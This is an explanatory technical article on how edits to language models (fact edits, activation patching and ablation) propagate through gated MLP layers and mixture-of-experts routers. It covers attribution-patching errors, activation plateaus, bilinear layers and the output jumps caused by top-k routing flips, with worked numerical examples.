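# How gated layers and expert routers change the effect of edits inside language models

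## Edits, gated layers and expert routers

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain those predictions by the computations inside the network, and much of its evidence comes from edits. An edit is a deliberate change to a model's weights (the numbers set by training) or to its activations (the numbers the model computes for each text). Researchers make an edit, measure its effect on the output, and infer what the edited part was doing. Engineers also use edits to correct facts that a model has wrong, or to delete parts of the model to save memory.

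Both uses depend on edit propagation, which is how an edit's effect passes through later layers to the output. Two common components make this propagation hard to predict. A gated MLP multiplies two functions of the same input, so its output does not change in proportion to its input. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer has a router that selects a few small networks out of many for each token, and a change in the router's input can change which networks it selects.

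### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep one running vector for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector, the residual stream, as a channel that carries information between layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes an output from it and adds that output back. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

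Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part. In the notation of Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, layer l updates the stream h to

h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + v_l

where a_l is the attention output and v_l the MLP output. Attention is where tokens exchange information: an attention head reads from the stream of one token and writes to the stream of another. The MLP (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each token alone. In its older form it multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary.

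The model normalises the stream vector, rescaling it to a standard size, before each attention or MLP part receives it. An edit that lengthens the vector in one direction therefore shrinks its components in all other directions in the next part's input. Below, u is the normalised vector that an MLP receives.

### Three kinds of edit

A weight change stays in place for every text the model processes afterwards. Researchers who edit facts usually change W, the last matrix of an MLP. Gu and colleagues, following earlier work, regard this matrix as an associative memory. It takes in a key, such as a vector k that encodes "the capital of France", and outputs a value, such as a vector that encodes "Paris". The editor looks for a small matrix Δ that brings (W + Δ)k close to a new value for each fact to be changed and keeps Δk near zero for all other keys.

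Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another, without changing the weights. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves an activation, such as the output of one MLP, then runs the Colosseum prompt with that MLP's output replaced by the saved one and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the patch tests for components that handle the landmark rather than those that handle English grammar.

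The direction of copying affects which components an experiment can identify. Suppose a behaviour needs both components A and B. Putting a corrupted A into a clean run breaks the behaviour, which shows that A is necessary. Putting a clean A into a corrupted run doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, so a researcher who ran only this second experiment would miss A.

Ablation removes a component to see what changes, either by setting its activation to zero or by replacing it with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero is not a special value in the model. They generally prefer patching in activations from a contrasting prompt, which tends to keep activations closer to those the model normally produces.

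### Following an edit to the output

Suppose an edit adds a vector δ to the stream just after layer 5 of a 48-layer model. The stream carries δ forward, since layer 6 can only add to it. But layer 6 now reads a different input, so its own output changes as well, and layer 7 reads the original stream plus δ plus the response of layer 6. Attention heads also copy part of the change into the streams of later tokens. By the end, the total change is δ plus the responses of 43 layers, each of them reacting to everything before it. Let h stand for the streams of all tokens together and f_l(h) for what layer l adds. Then the change obeys

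δ_l = δ_(l−1) + f_l(h_(l−1) + δ_(l−1)) − f_l(h_(l−1))

This equation is exact, but using it requires a new run of the model for every edit. Replacing the difference on the right with a derivative takes less computation and gives δ_l ≈ (I + J_l)δ_(l−1), where I is the identity matrix and J_l holds the derivatives of layer l at the original activations. The effect of all the later layers is then a single matrix, the product of their individual matrices. Under this approximation, doubling an edit doubles its effect, and two edits made together have the sum of their separate effects. This is the source of the usual assumption that small changes have small and roughly additive effects.

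Attribution patching is this assumption turned into a tool. It estimates the effects of thousands of possible patches from a single backward pass, the computation that yields derivatives. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write M for the score of interest, such as the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris". The true effect of a patch is M(a + δ) − M(a), the estimate is ∇M · δ, and the error is

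½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. For two patches at once, the error also contains cross terms that link one patch to the other, and these are the departures from additivity.

The estimate can be poor even in dense models, which use all their MLP weights for every token. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated with true effects and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27), with estimates roughly twice the true size. For one badly misjudged connection, the effect rose steeply as the patch began and then flattened, so the initial slope overstated the full effect. Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the layers downstream of the patch. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04).

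The errors are unevenly spread, however. In a GPT-2 example in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components accounted for 80% of the total error. A researcher can often find such components and measure them exactly. The linear approximation is thus a useful first guess in dense models, but the corrections to it depend on smoothness. Zhang and Wang assume that M is twice continuously differentiable along the straight path from the old activation to the new one. They note that the standard activation functions, softmax and normalisation meet this condition in ordinary use. Top-k routing does not, because its output can jump where two experts tie.

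### Gated MLPs

*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed replacing the first half of the older MLP with a product of two projections of the input. With the nonlinear function written as σ, the resulting layer is

MLP(u) = W_down[(W_up u) ⊙ σ(W_gate u)]

W_up and W_gate each turn u into a longer list of numbers, with one entry per neuron. The function σ acts on the list from W_gate, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and W_down maps the products back to the width of the residual stream. In the popular SwiGLU version, σ is the Swish function, z times the logistic sigmoid of z, which is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z.

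If a neuron's up-projection is 3 and its gate projection is 4, σ gives about 3.93 and the neuron contributes 11.8 times its column of W_down. If the gate projection is −4 instead, σ gives about −0.07 and the contribution falls to −0.2 times that column. The gate can therefore reduce a neuron's contribution almost to zero, though it does so gradually. Because both projections take the same input u, an upstream edit changes both factors at once, which makes the response nonlinear in a way that the older MLP's was not.

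### Mixture-of-experts layers

An MoE layer replaces the single MLP with N smaller ones, the experts, and runs only k of them for each token. The computation has four steps.

1. The router, a small linear map, gives each expert n a score s_n = u · e_n, where e_n is a learned vector belonging to that expert.
2. Top-k selection keeps the set S of the k experts with the highest scores.
3. A softmax over the selected scores turns them into gate weights that sum to one: g_n = exp(s_n) / Σ_(j in S) exp(s_j) for n in S, and g_n = 0 for all other experts.
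4. The layer adds up the outputs of the selected experts, each multiplied by its gate weight: v = Σ_(n in S) g_n E_n(u).

Each expert E_n is usually a gated MLP with its own W_up, W_gate and W_down. "Gate" therefore refers to two things, since each gate inside an expert scales one neuron and the router's gate weight scales the expert's whole output.

For example, a layer with four experts A, B, C and D, scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0, and k = 2 runs only A and B, with gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The routing margin is the gap between the scores of the last expert chosen and the first one left out, which is 0.1 in this case. A token's route is the set of experts it uses at each layer, and a route flip is a change in the selected set at some layer. An edit that shifts u by δu shifts expert n's score by δu · e_n, so two edits of equal size can have very different effects on the route, depending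 on their direction.

Models differ in the third step. Mixtral follows it as given (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, *Mixtral of Experts*, 2024), as does GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). Qwen3-30B-A3B rescales the weights of the chosen experts to sum to one, which gives the same formula (*Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, 2026). In OLMoE's published equation, the softmax instead runs over all the experts before selection (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, *OLMoE*, 2024). In the example, A and B would then receive 0.57 and 0.21, and the remaining 0.22 would belong to experts that don't run. An edit that raises C's score therefore lowers the weights of A and B in OLMoE even if C isn't selected, whereas in the other models C has no influence until it is selected.

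Experimenters also have to decide whether to keep the original routes during an edit (fixed routing) or let every later router select experts again (free routing). Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) used fixed routing in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. When they suppressed an expert, they did not replace it with another or change the remaining gate weights. This isolates the expert's contribution to the original run, but does not show what the model would do if the expert were missing and the router could select a replacement.

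### What a circuit is

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". When researchers claim to have found a circuit in a real model, they usually mean that its components suffice for the behaviour on a particular range of prompts, and seldom that the set is the smallest possible. Some models also contain backup components, which take over when an edit disables the usual ones. In an MoE model, researchers must also choose what to count as a component, since patching a whole MoE layer can restore a prediction without showing which experts contributed.

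### The models that recur

An edit requires access to a model's weights, or at least the ability to read and overwrite its activations. The published evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Four of these recur throughout the literature, and a fifth, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, appears often enough to list. The last column gives the number of different sets of experts to which one layer could route a token.

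| Model | Layers | Experts per MoE layer | k | Parameters, total / active per token | Possible expert sets per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 30.5 / 3.3 billion | about 1.4 trillion |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 47 / 13 billion | 28 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 6.9 / 1.3 billion | about 4.4 billion |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 32 | 4 | 20.9 / 3.6 billion | 35,960 |
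| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 | 64, plus 2 shared | 6 | about 16 / 2 billion | about 75 million |

The figures for Qwen3 come mainly from Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), and those for DeepSeek's layers and experts from *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (2025). DeepSeek's two shared experts run for every token regardless of routing, so a change in routing cannot replace all of a layer's output. DeepSeek's first layer has an ordinary MLP and no router.

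These models differ in design as well as size. An expert in Mixtral has 14,336 neurons and one in OLMoE has 1,024. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) lists 768 for Qwen3 and 2,880 for GPT-OSS-20B. Swapping one of Mixtral's two large active experts is therefore a different change from swapping one of Qwen3's eight small ones. GPT-OSS-20B also departs from the standard gated MLP. OpenAI describes its SwiGLU as unconventional, with a limit on the size of values and an added residual connection.

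All five models in the table are small by current standards. *Reproducible Evaluation of MoE Expert Caching* (2026) uses the specification of a frontier-scale model that has 92 MoE layers and activates 16 of 896 experts in each. Applying results from the five models to one of that size, or to closed commercial models, is extrapolation.

### Scaling a computation or replacing it

In the four-expert example, suppose an edit in an earlier layer lowers B's score from 1.0 to 0.95. A and B still run, with gate weights of 0.74 and 0.26, and the layer does nearly what it did before. If the edit had lowered the score to 0.85, C would have replaced B, and the layer would have added the output of an expert that did not run originally.

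In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction for the case where an engineer deletes an expert and the router selects another in its place. They split the resulting error into two terms. The renormalisation error rescales the surviving experts' outputs without changing their directions. The substitution error, which they consider dominant, contains the difference between the deleted expert's output and its replacement's.

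An edit can scale a computation or replace it with another. This distinction is sharp in an MoE model but blurred in a dense one, where a closing gate gradually removes a neuron's contribution. As long as the same experts run in an MoE model, the derivatives at the original activations describe how each expert will respond to a small enough edit. They can't predict what a newly selected expert computes, because that expert's output had a weight of zero in the original run.

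## How a gated MLP responds to a small change

### Why the output does not jump

A gated MLP is continuous, which means that its output changes by less than any chosen amount if the change in its input is small enough. Each of its steps (the matrix products, the function σ and the entry-by-entry multiplication) is continuous, and so is any chain of continuous steps. The gates therefore adjust neurons by degrees, although researchers often describe them as switching neurons on and off. A top-k router, in contrast, can make the output of an MoE layer jump.

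Gates differ in how their slope changes. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* defined a family of layers that are identical except for σ. ReGLU uses ReLU, or max(0, z), which is continuous, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. SwiGLU uses Swish (also called SiLU), whose slope changes smoothly, from 0.07 at z = −1 to 0.5 at z = 0 and 0.93 at z = +1. Below about z = −1.28 the slope is slightly negative, so a small increase in z moves σ further from zero. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU. Google's Gemma models use GEGLU, in which σ is GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape.

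### One neuron, worked through

Let p be a neuron's up-projection and g its gate projection, so that its activation is y = p·σ(g). An upstream edit changes p by Δp and g by Δg. If Δσ stands for σ(g + Δg) − σ(g), the change in the activation is exactly

Δy = σ(g)·Δp + p·Δσ + Δp·Δσ

The first term is the effect of changing only the up-projection, and the second is the effect of changing only the gate value. The third is the cross term, which appears only when both change.

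A first-order prediction keeps the first term, replaces Δσ in the second with σ′(g)·Δg, and drops the third. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expansion for a whole layer, with two parts called the un-gated and gated paths and a remainder that is second order in the size of the edit. The remainder comes from the curvature of σ and the cross term. Halving a small edit cuts both to about a quarter, so first-order predictions work for tiny edits and get worse as edits grow.

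Suppose p stays at 2 while g moves from −1 to +1. With SiLU, the activation starts at −0.54. The slope of σ at g = −1 is 0.07, so the linear prediction for the end point is −0.54 + 2 × 0.07 × 2, or about −0.25. The true value is 1.46, so the activation rises by 2.00, about seven times the predicted 0.29. The table repeats the calculation for other gates.

| Gate function | Activation at g = −1 | Slope of σ at −1 | Linear prediction at g = +1 | True activation at g = +1 |
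|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (σ(z) = z) | −2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| ReLU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| GELU | −0.32 | −0.08 | −0.65 | 1.68 |
| SiLU | −0.54 | 0.07 | −0.25 | 1.46 |

With GELU, the prediction even has the wrong sign. These activations all change continuously. If the SiLU gate moves only from −1 to −0.9, the predicted change is 0.014 and the true change is 0.018, an error of less than a fifth.

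The error also depends on the direction of the change. When the gate closes from g = +1 to g = −1, the linear prediction is −2.25 and the true value is −0.54. The derivative underestimates the effect of opening this gate by a factor of seven and overestimates the effect of closing it by a factor of almost two. Patching from a clean run into a corrupted one can therefore produce different errors from patching the other way, even at the same neuron.

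The cross term can also be large. Suppose the same edit that opens the gate also raises p from 2 to 3. The three exact terms are then −0.27, 2.00 and 1.00 (the cross term), so the activation rises by 2.73. The first-order terms are −0.27 and 0.29, which almost cancel, so the linear prediction is a rise of 0.02.

### Activation patterns and linear regions

In the older MLP with ReLU, a neuron is active when its input is positive and passes that input through unchanged. Otherwise it outputs zero. The list of active neurons for a given input is the activation pattern. All inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides, called a polytope, and the MLP is exactly linear within that region because the same neurons stay active throughout. An edit can move the input across a boundary into another region, where the pattern is different.

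When an edit pushes the input across a border of the region, one neuron becomes active or inactive. If neuron j has input weights w_j and output weights o_j, becoming active adds the matrix o_j w_jᵀ to the MLP's derivatives. The output doesn't jump, because the neuron's contribution is zero at the border. Beyond it, the old linear formula is off by an amount that grows in proportion to the distance past the border. One crossing therefore matters little at first, but after hundreds of crossings the original derivatives may be of little use.

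A ReLU gate has the same kind of border, at g = 0, but an active neuron in a ReGLU layer outputs the product of two linear functions, so the layer is quadratic within each region. The slope changes at the border by an amount proportional to the up-projection p, so a gate can cross zero with almost no effect if p is small. A SiLU gate has no borders, and the sign of g is a convenient label for a gradual change. A whole transformer is not piecewise linear either, because attention and normalisation also curve its response.

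### What trained gates do

How often both factors change together depends on the trained weights. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared the weight vectors of every MLP neuron in 12 dense models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In most neurons, the gate vector (a row of W_gate) and the up-projection vector (the matching row of W_up) are nearly orthogonal.

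An edit along the gate vector of such a neuron changes g but leaves p almost unchanged, so it produces almost no cross term. An edit that overlaps with both vectors does produce one. There is reason to expect such edits, because in Gerstner and Schütze's case studies the two orthogonal vectors often detect the same concept, which they call double checking. For example, if the gate vector is (1, 0) and the up-projection vector is (0, 1), the direction (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with each. The neuron then has a positive activation only when both projections are positive, which makes it more selective than a neuron with a single input vector. An edit that adds the concept increases both factors at once, and the derivative at the original activation does not include their joint effect.

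The same comparison shows that in Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons, and as many as half in layers 7 to 11, write to a direction similar to one they detect. More than 80% of these are "conditional enrichment" neurons, which strengthen a direction already present in the stream when a separate gate condition holds. In the last few layers of all 12 models, neurons tend to weaken the directions they detect. Some layers may therefore amplify an early edit before later layers reduce it. This is an inference from the weights, and Gerstner and Schütze had not yet tested it by ablation.

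They also found a neuron in OLMo-7B whose behaviour depends on the small negative values of Swish. This neuron usually suppresses the word "again". When "again" is a plausible next word and is already weakly present in the stream, the gate value is slightly below zero, whereas a ReLU gate would output zero. The negative value flips the sign of the activation, so the neuron promotes "again" instead.

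Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, show that nearly closed gates matter to a whole model. They ranked the neurons in each layer by how far the distribution of their gate projections departs from a bell curve, then set every negative gate projection to zero in the top few per cent. SiLU never falls below −0.28, so this changes each gate's output by at most 0.28 before the up-projection multiplies it. Doing this to 2% of neurons doubled perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Doubling it in Qwen3 8B took 5%. Changing the top 1% of neurons did as much damage as changing the bottom 20% to 50%. Nearly closed gates clearly contribute to these models' predictions, so an edit that nudges many of them can have a substantial effect without opening any.

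### Moving an activation step by step

A whole model's response combines the responses of thousands of such neurons over many layers. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) measured this combined response in dense OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took two prompts, A and B, and recorded the last token's residual stream after the first layer for each. They then ran prompt A with that activation replaced by a blend of the two recorded activations, moving from pure A to pure B in 50 even steps, and measured how far the final layer's activation moved from its original value.

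For prompts with different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in", the output of Qwen2-0.5B hardly changed at first, then changed steeply near the middle of the curve, and hardly changed after that. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts of the curve stable regions. For prompts with similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line. Over 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the steep part became steeper with model size and with training, and models with random weights gave almost straight lines.

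These stable regions are much larger than the linear regions of a ReLU network. During one interpolation in Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign while the output crossed a single steep boundary. The number of sign changes is therefore a poor guide to the effect of an edit. Most sign changes have little effect individually, and the large response occurs where many of them combine.

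These plateaus also occur in GPT-2, whose MLPs have no gates, so gating is not their cause. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations of the smallest GPT-2 in random directions and found that the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They found no plateau when they started from artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also reports no plateau for activations assembled from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break each activation into a few components. A model's tolerance of small edits may therefore depend on starting from an activation that real text produces.

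In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) tested which component of GPT-2 Large produces the plateaus. They repeated the interpolation while holding either the attention outputs or the MLP outputs at their averages over all steps. Freezing attention made little difference, while freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus entirely. A version of the model without layer normalisation gave nearly the same curves as the original. The MLPs' derivatives were largest at the boundary, where more neurons also changed sign per unit of distance. Each additional layer between the edit and the measurement made the boundary sharper, so the abrupt change at the output is the product of many smooth responses in sequence.

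The direction of an edit matters as well as its size. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations at an early layer of six dense models and recorded the angle at which the response near the output crossed a threshold. They compared directions that represent a concept, such as wealth or gender, with mixtures of two such directions. If only the size of an edit mattered, the threshold angles for all mixtures would lie on an ellipse, which corresponds to an exponent of 2 in their formula. Random directions gave an exponent of about 2 and concept directions about 2.3, so the models responded more readily to a pure concept than to a mixture. The difference is consistent but modest, since an exponent of 2.3 implies that an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a rotation only about 5% larger than a pure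 concept does. The six models include Gemma-2-9B, although Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to the pattern.

Edits can also fade with depth. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), researchers added a vector to the residual stream and compared the result with an unedited run at each later layer. The difference along the added direction shrank roughly exponentially, and the edited stream became more similar to the original. Later layers must therefore have written something close to the opposite of the added vector into the stream. One possible cause is the late neurons that Gerstner and Schütze describe, which weaken the directions they detect.

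### Evidence that layers are nearly linear

Other work finds more linearity than these curves suggest. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) report that a linear model approximates each transformer layer well and that a layer's derivatives are strongly correlated across different input activations. They use these derivatives to plan edits at every layer, for example to steer a model away from toxic text. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) reports that small linear models capture a language model's local response increasingly well as the language model grows.

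The two sets of results concern different changes. Skifstad and colleagues compare activations that real prompts produce, whereas the steep boundaries lie at blends of two activations, which real prompts might not produce. Part of the correlation may also come from the residual stream, which adds the identity matrix to a layer's derivative at every point. Unlike a one-off edit, their method also reads the actual activation at each layer and adjusts the next edit accordingly, which can keep an error at one layer from growing. A reasonable reading is that linear prediction works for small edits around real activations, particularly over one layer, and loses accuracy when an edit is large enough to reach a boundary or has many layers to cross.

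### Where attribution patching fails

Attribution patching uses derivatives at the original activation, so its estimates can have the same error as in the worked neuron. Researchers accept this because exact patching takes far more compute. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt involves 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, each of which would need its own run. Researchers therefore rank components with attribution patching and measure only the highest-ranked ones exactly, which reveals any false positives. The more serious errors are false negatives, important components with estimates so low that nobody checks them.

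Kramár and colleagues identified two sources of false negatives in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. The first is saturation. Each attention head uses a softmax to divide its attention among tokens, and when one token already receives nearly all of it, the softmax is almost flat. The derivative is therefore close to zero even if the patch would move the attention elsewhere. They address this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using derivatives only for the rest of the model.

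The second source is cancellation. A component affects the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers, and the two effects can have opposite signs. If the direct effect is five times the total, the indirect effect is minus four times the total, and overestimating its size by a quarter brings the estimated total to zero. In two of the three most serious false negatives they highlighted among neurons, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total. To correct for this, they repeat the estimate with the derivatives through one layer at a time set to zero, and average the absolute values of the results. Even without these remedies, attribution patching found important components with less compute than the alternatives they tried.

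Pythia's MLPs use GELU without a separate gate, so these experiments do not measure how much error gated MLPs add. The flat region of the softmax still causes the same problem as a SiLU gate at −1, where the slope is 0.07. Kramár and colleagues also patched each neuron's activation after the nonlinearity, because its effect on the output is closer to linear. A researcher can do the same in a gated MLP by patching the product p·σ(g), which avoids that neuron's own gate but not the gates of later layers.

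A more general remedy is to average derivatives taken at several points between the two runs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the common version, which moves the token embeddings in equal steps from one prompt to the other and averages the derivatives at those steps. In the worked neuron, the slopes at g = −1, 0 and +1 average 0.5, which gives a predicted change of 2.00. This matches the true change exactly because the example is symmetric about zero. In other cases the average will usually still improve on a single slope from a flat region, but it requires one backward pass per step. *RelP* (2025) replaces the derivatives with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that uses fixed rules to attribute the output to earlier parts of the network, working backwards layer by layer. It reports closer agreement with exact patching, using about as much compute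 as the original method.

### Bilinear MLPs

Removing the gate's nonlinearity altogether leaves σ(z) = z and an activation of p·g. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* included this bilinear layer among its options. The change in one neuron is then

Δy = g·Δp + p·Δg + Δp·Δg

The gate is linear, so the cross term is the only part of the response that isn't linear in the edit, and the formula is exact for edits of any size.

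The same holds for the whole layer. Choose a direction r in the residual stream, such as the one that raises the logit of "Paris". The layer's output along r is a weighted sum of products of two linear functions of the input u, and one can write it as uᵀQu, where Q is a symmetric matrix that depends only on r and the layer's weights. An edit δ to the input changes this output by exactly

2uᵀQδ + δᵀQδ

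The second derivative is 2Q for every input. In a SwiGLU layer, the second derivative depends on the value of every gate, so a researcher has to run the model on a text to find it.

The output along r can be written in terms of the eigenvectors of Q, which are the directions that Q only stretches. If e_i are the eigenvectors and λ_i their eigenvalues, the output along r is the sum of λ_i(e_i·u)². The effects of two edits along different eigenvectors add exactly, and an edit along an eigenvector with an eigenvalue near zero has almost no effect on the output along r. A researcher can therefore tell from the weights alone which changes to the layer's input will interact. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) introduced a method for splitting a bilinear layer into such eigenvector features. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues applied eigendecomposition to toy tasks, image classifiers and language models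 in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024). They found that a few interpretable eigenvectors accounted for much of the structure, and that bilinear layers performed competitively with standard ones.

These exact predictions apply to one layer at a time. Two bilinear layers in sequence produce terms of degree four in the original input, and three produce terms of degree eight. Attention and normalisation also add curvature. The approach requires a model with bilinear layers, but the widely used Llama, Qwen and Gemma families have SwiGLU or GEGLU gates.

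## Where top-k routing jumps, and how large the jump is

### A margin that guarantees the same experts

A top-k router ranks scores, so an edit changes the selected set only if it reverses the order of a selected expert and an unselected one. Let m be the routing margin, and suppose that an edit changes expert n's score by δs_n. For any selected expert i and any unselected expert j, the difference s_i − s_j is at least m before the edit. After the edit it is at least

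m − |δs_i| − |δs_j|

If no score moves by as much as m/2, this quantity is positive for every such pair, and the router selects the same experts. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, prove this condition and derive from it a limit on the change in the router's input. In the notation used here, δs_n = δu · e_n, so the selected set cannot change if δu is shorter than m divided by twice the length of the longest expert vector.

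The condition is sufficient but not necessary. An edit that raises every score by 5 has no effect on routing, because selection and the softmax depend only on differences between scores. A flip occurs exactly when, for some selected i and unselected j,

s_i − s_j + δu · (e_i − e_j) < 0

The shortest edit that brings this pair to a tie has length (s_i − s_j)/‖e_i − e_j‖ and points along e_j − e_i. A layer has k(N − k) such pairs, or 12 in Mixtral and 960 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The pair with the smallest score gap isn't always the easiest to swap, since a pair with a larger gap may have expert vectors that are further apart.

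The differences between N expert vectors span at most N − 1 directions, or 63 in OLMoE. An edit to u at right angles to all of these directions cannot change the route at that layer, however large the edit is. Labzin and colleagues checked this by keeping only the part of each router's input that lies in these directions. Each router selected the same experts as before, and the model's loss did not change.

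Routing often depends on directions other than those in which the stream varies most. Labzin and colleagues trained one linear decoder on OLMoE's 63 routing directions and another on the stream's top 63 principal components, its directions of greatest variation. The first decoder recovered 99.8% of the selected experts, and the second recovered 66.9%. A small edit to the stream can therefore change which experts are selected even when a much larger one does not.

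Yu, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation*, state the same half-margin condition but note that it applies before capacity limits. Some systems limit how many tokens an expert may process at once and drop the excess. In these systems, a token can lose an expert because other tokens' scores changed, even if its own did not.

### The jump at a tie

Suppose that an edit gradually moves u until selected expert i and unselected expert j have equal scores. Just before the tie, the softmax gives expert i the weight exp(s_i) divided by the sum over the selected experts. Just after it, expert j has taken i's place with the same score, so the sum is the same and j receives the same weight. The other k − 1 experts keep their weights. If g is the gate weight that i and j share at the tie, the layer's outputs on the two sides differ by

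g(E_i(u) − E_j(u))

This difference does not shrink, however small the last step across the tie is. The formula also holds in OLMoE, because its softmax denominator includes all the experts, selected or not.

If we raise C's score to 0.98 in the earlier four-expert layer, the scores are 2.0, 1.00, 0.98 and −1.0, and the routing margin is 0.02. A and B still run, with gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27. We assume the outputs of A, B and C are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and ignore the slight change in them as u moves.

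An edit that lowers B's score by 0.009 and raises C's by 0.009 doesn't change which experts are selected. B's gate weight falls by 0.0018, A's rises by the same amount, and the layer's output moves by about 0.0025. If both scores move by 0.011, they become 0.989 and 0.991, and C replaces B. The output loses 0.27 times B's vector and gains 0.27 times C's, so it moves by 0.27 × √2, or about 0.38. The second edit is about a fifth larger than the first but moves the output roughly 150 times as far. The output has a length of 0.78, so the swap moves it by almost half that length.

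The size of the jump depends on g and on how much the two experts' outputs differ. If the outputs of B and C had a cosine similarity of 0.9, the jump would be 0.12, and if they pointed in opposite directions, it would be 0.54. Raising A's score to 6.0 would cut B's gate weight to 0.007 and the jump to about 0.01. A flip can have almost no effect when the two experts do nearly the same thing for this token or when the router gives its last choice very little weight.

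An expert at the tie has the lowest score in the selected set, so g cannot exceed 1/k when the gate weights sum to one. In OLMoE the limit is 1/(k + 1), because at least k + 1 experts have scores as high as the tied value and all of them share the total. The table gives these limits, and its last column shows the largest possible jump relative to the length of the layer's whole output, assuming that all the experts' outputs have equal length and are at right angles to each other.

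| Router | k | Largest gate weight at a tie | Largest jump relative to the layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1, softmax over the selected expert | 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

With top-1 routing, a flip replaces everything the routed experts contribute. Running more experts makes each swap smaller, but the relative jump shrinks only as √(2/k), because the layer's output also gets shorter when it sums more vectors at right angles with smaller weights. At k = 8, a single swap can change the output by half its length. Actual jumps will usually be smaller than these limits, because the tied expert tends to have a lower weight than the others and different experts' outputs may overlap.

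### A bias that affects selection only

Some MoE models, including DeepSeek-V3, add a bias b_n to each expert's score when selecting experts, but compute the gate weights from the original scores. The bias spreads tokens more evenly by favouring experts that have received too few. The half-margin condition still holds if m is the gap between biased scores, since a constant bias doesn't change how far an edit moves the scores.

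The jump formula does change. At a selection tie s_i + b_i equals s_j + b_j, so s_i and s_j differ whenever the biases do, and the two experts receive different gate weights g_i and g_j. The weights of the other selected experts must also change for the total to remain one. Let V be the weighted average output of those other experts, whose relative weights stay the same. The output on j's side of the tie minus the output on i's side is then

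g_j(E_j − V) − g_i(E_i − V)

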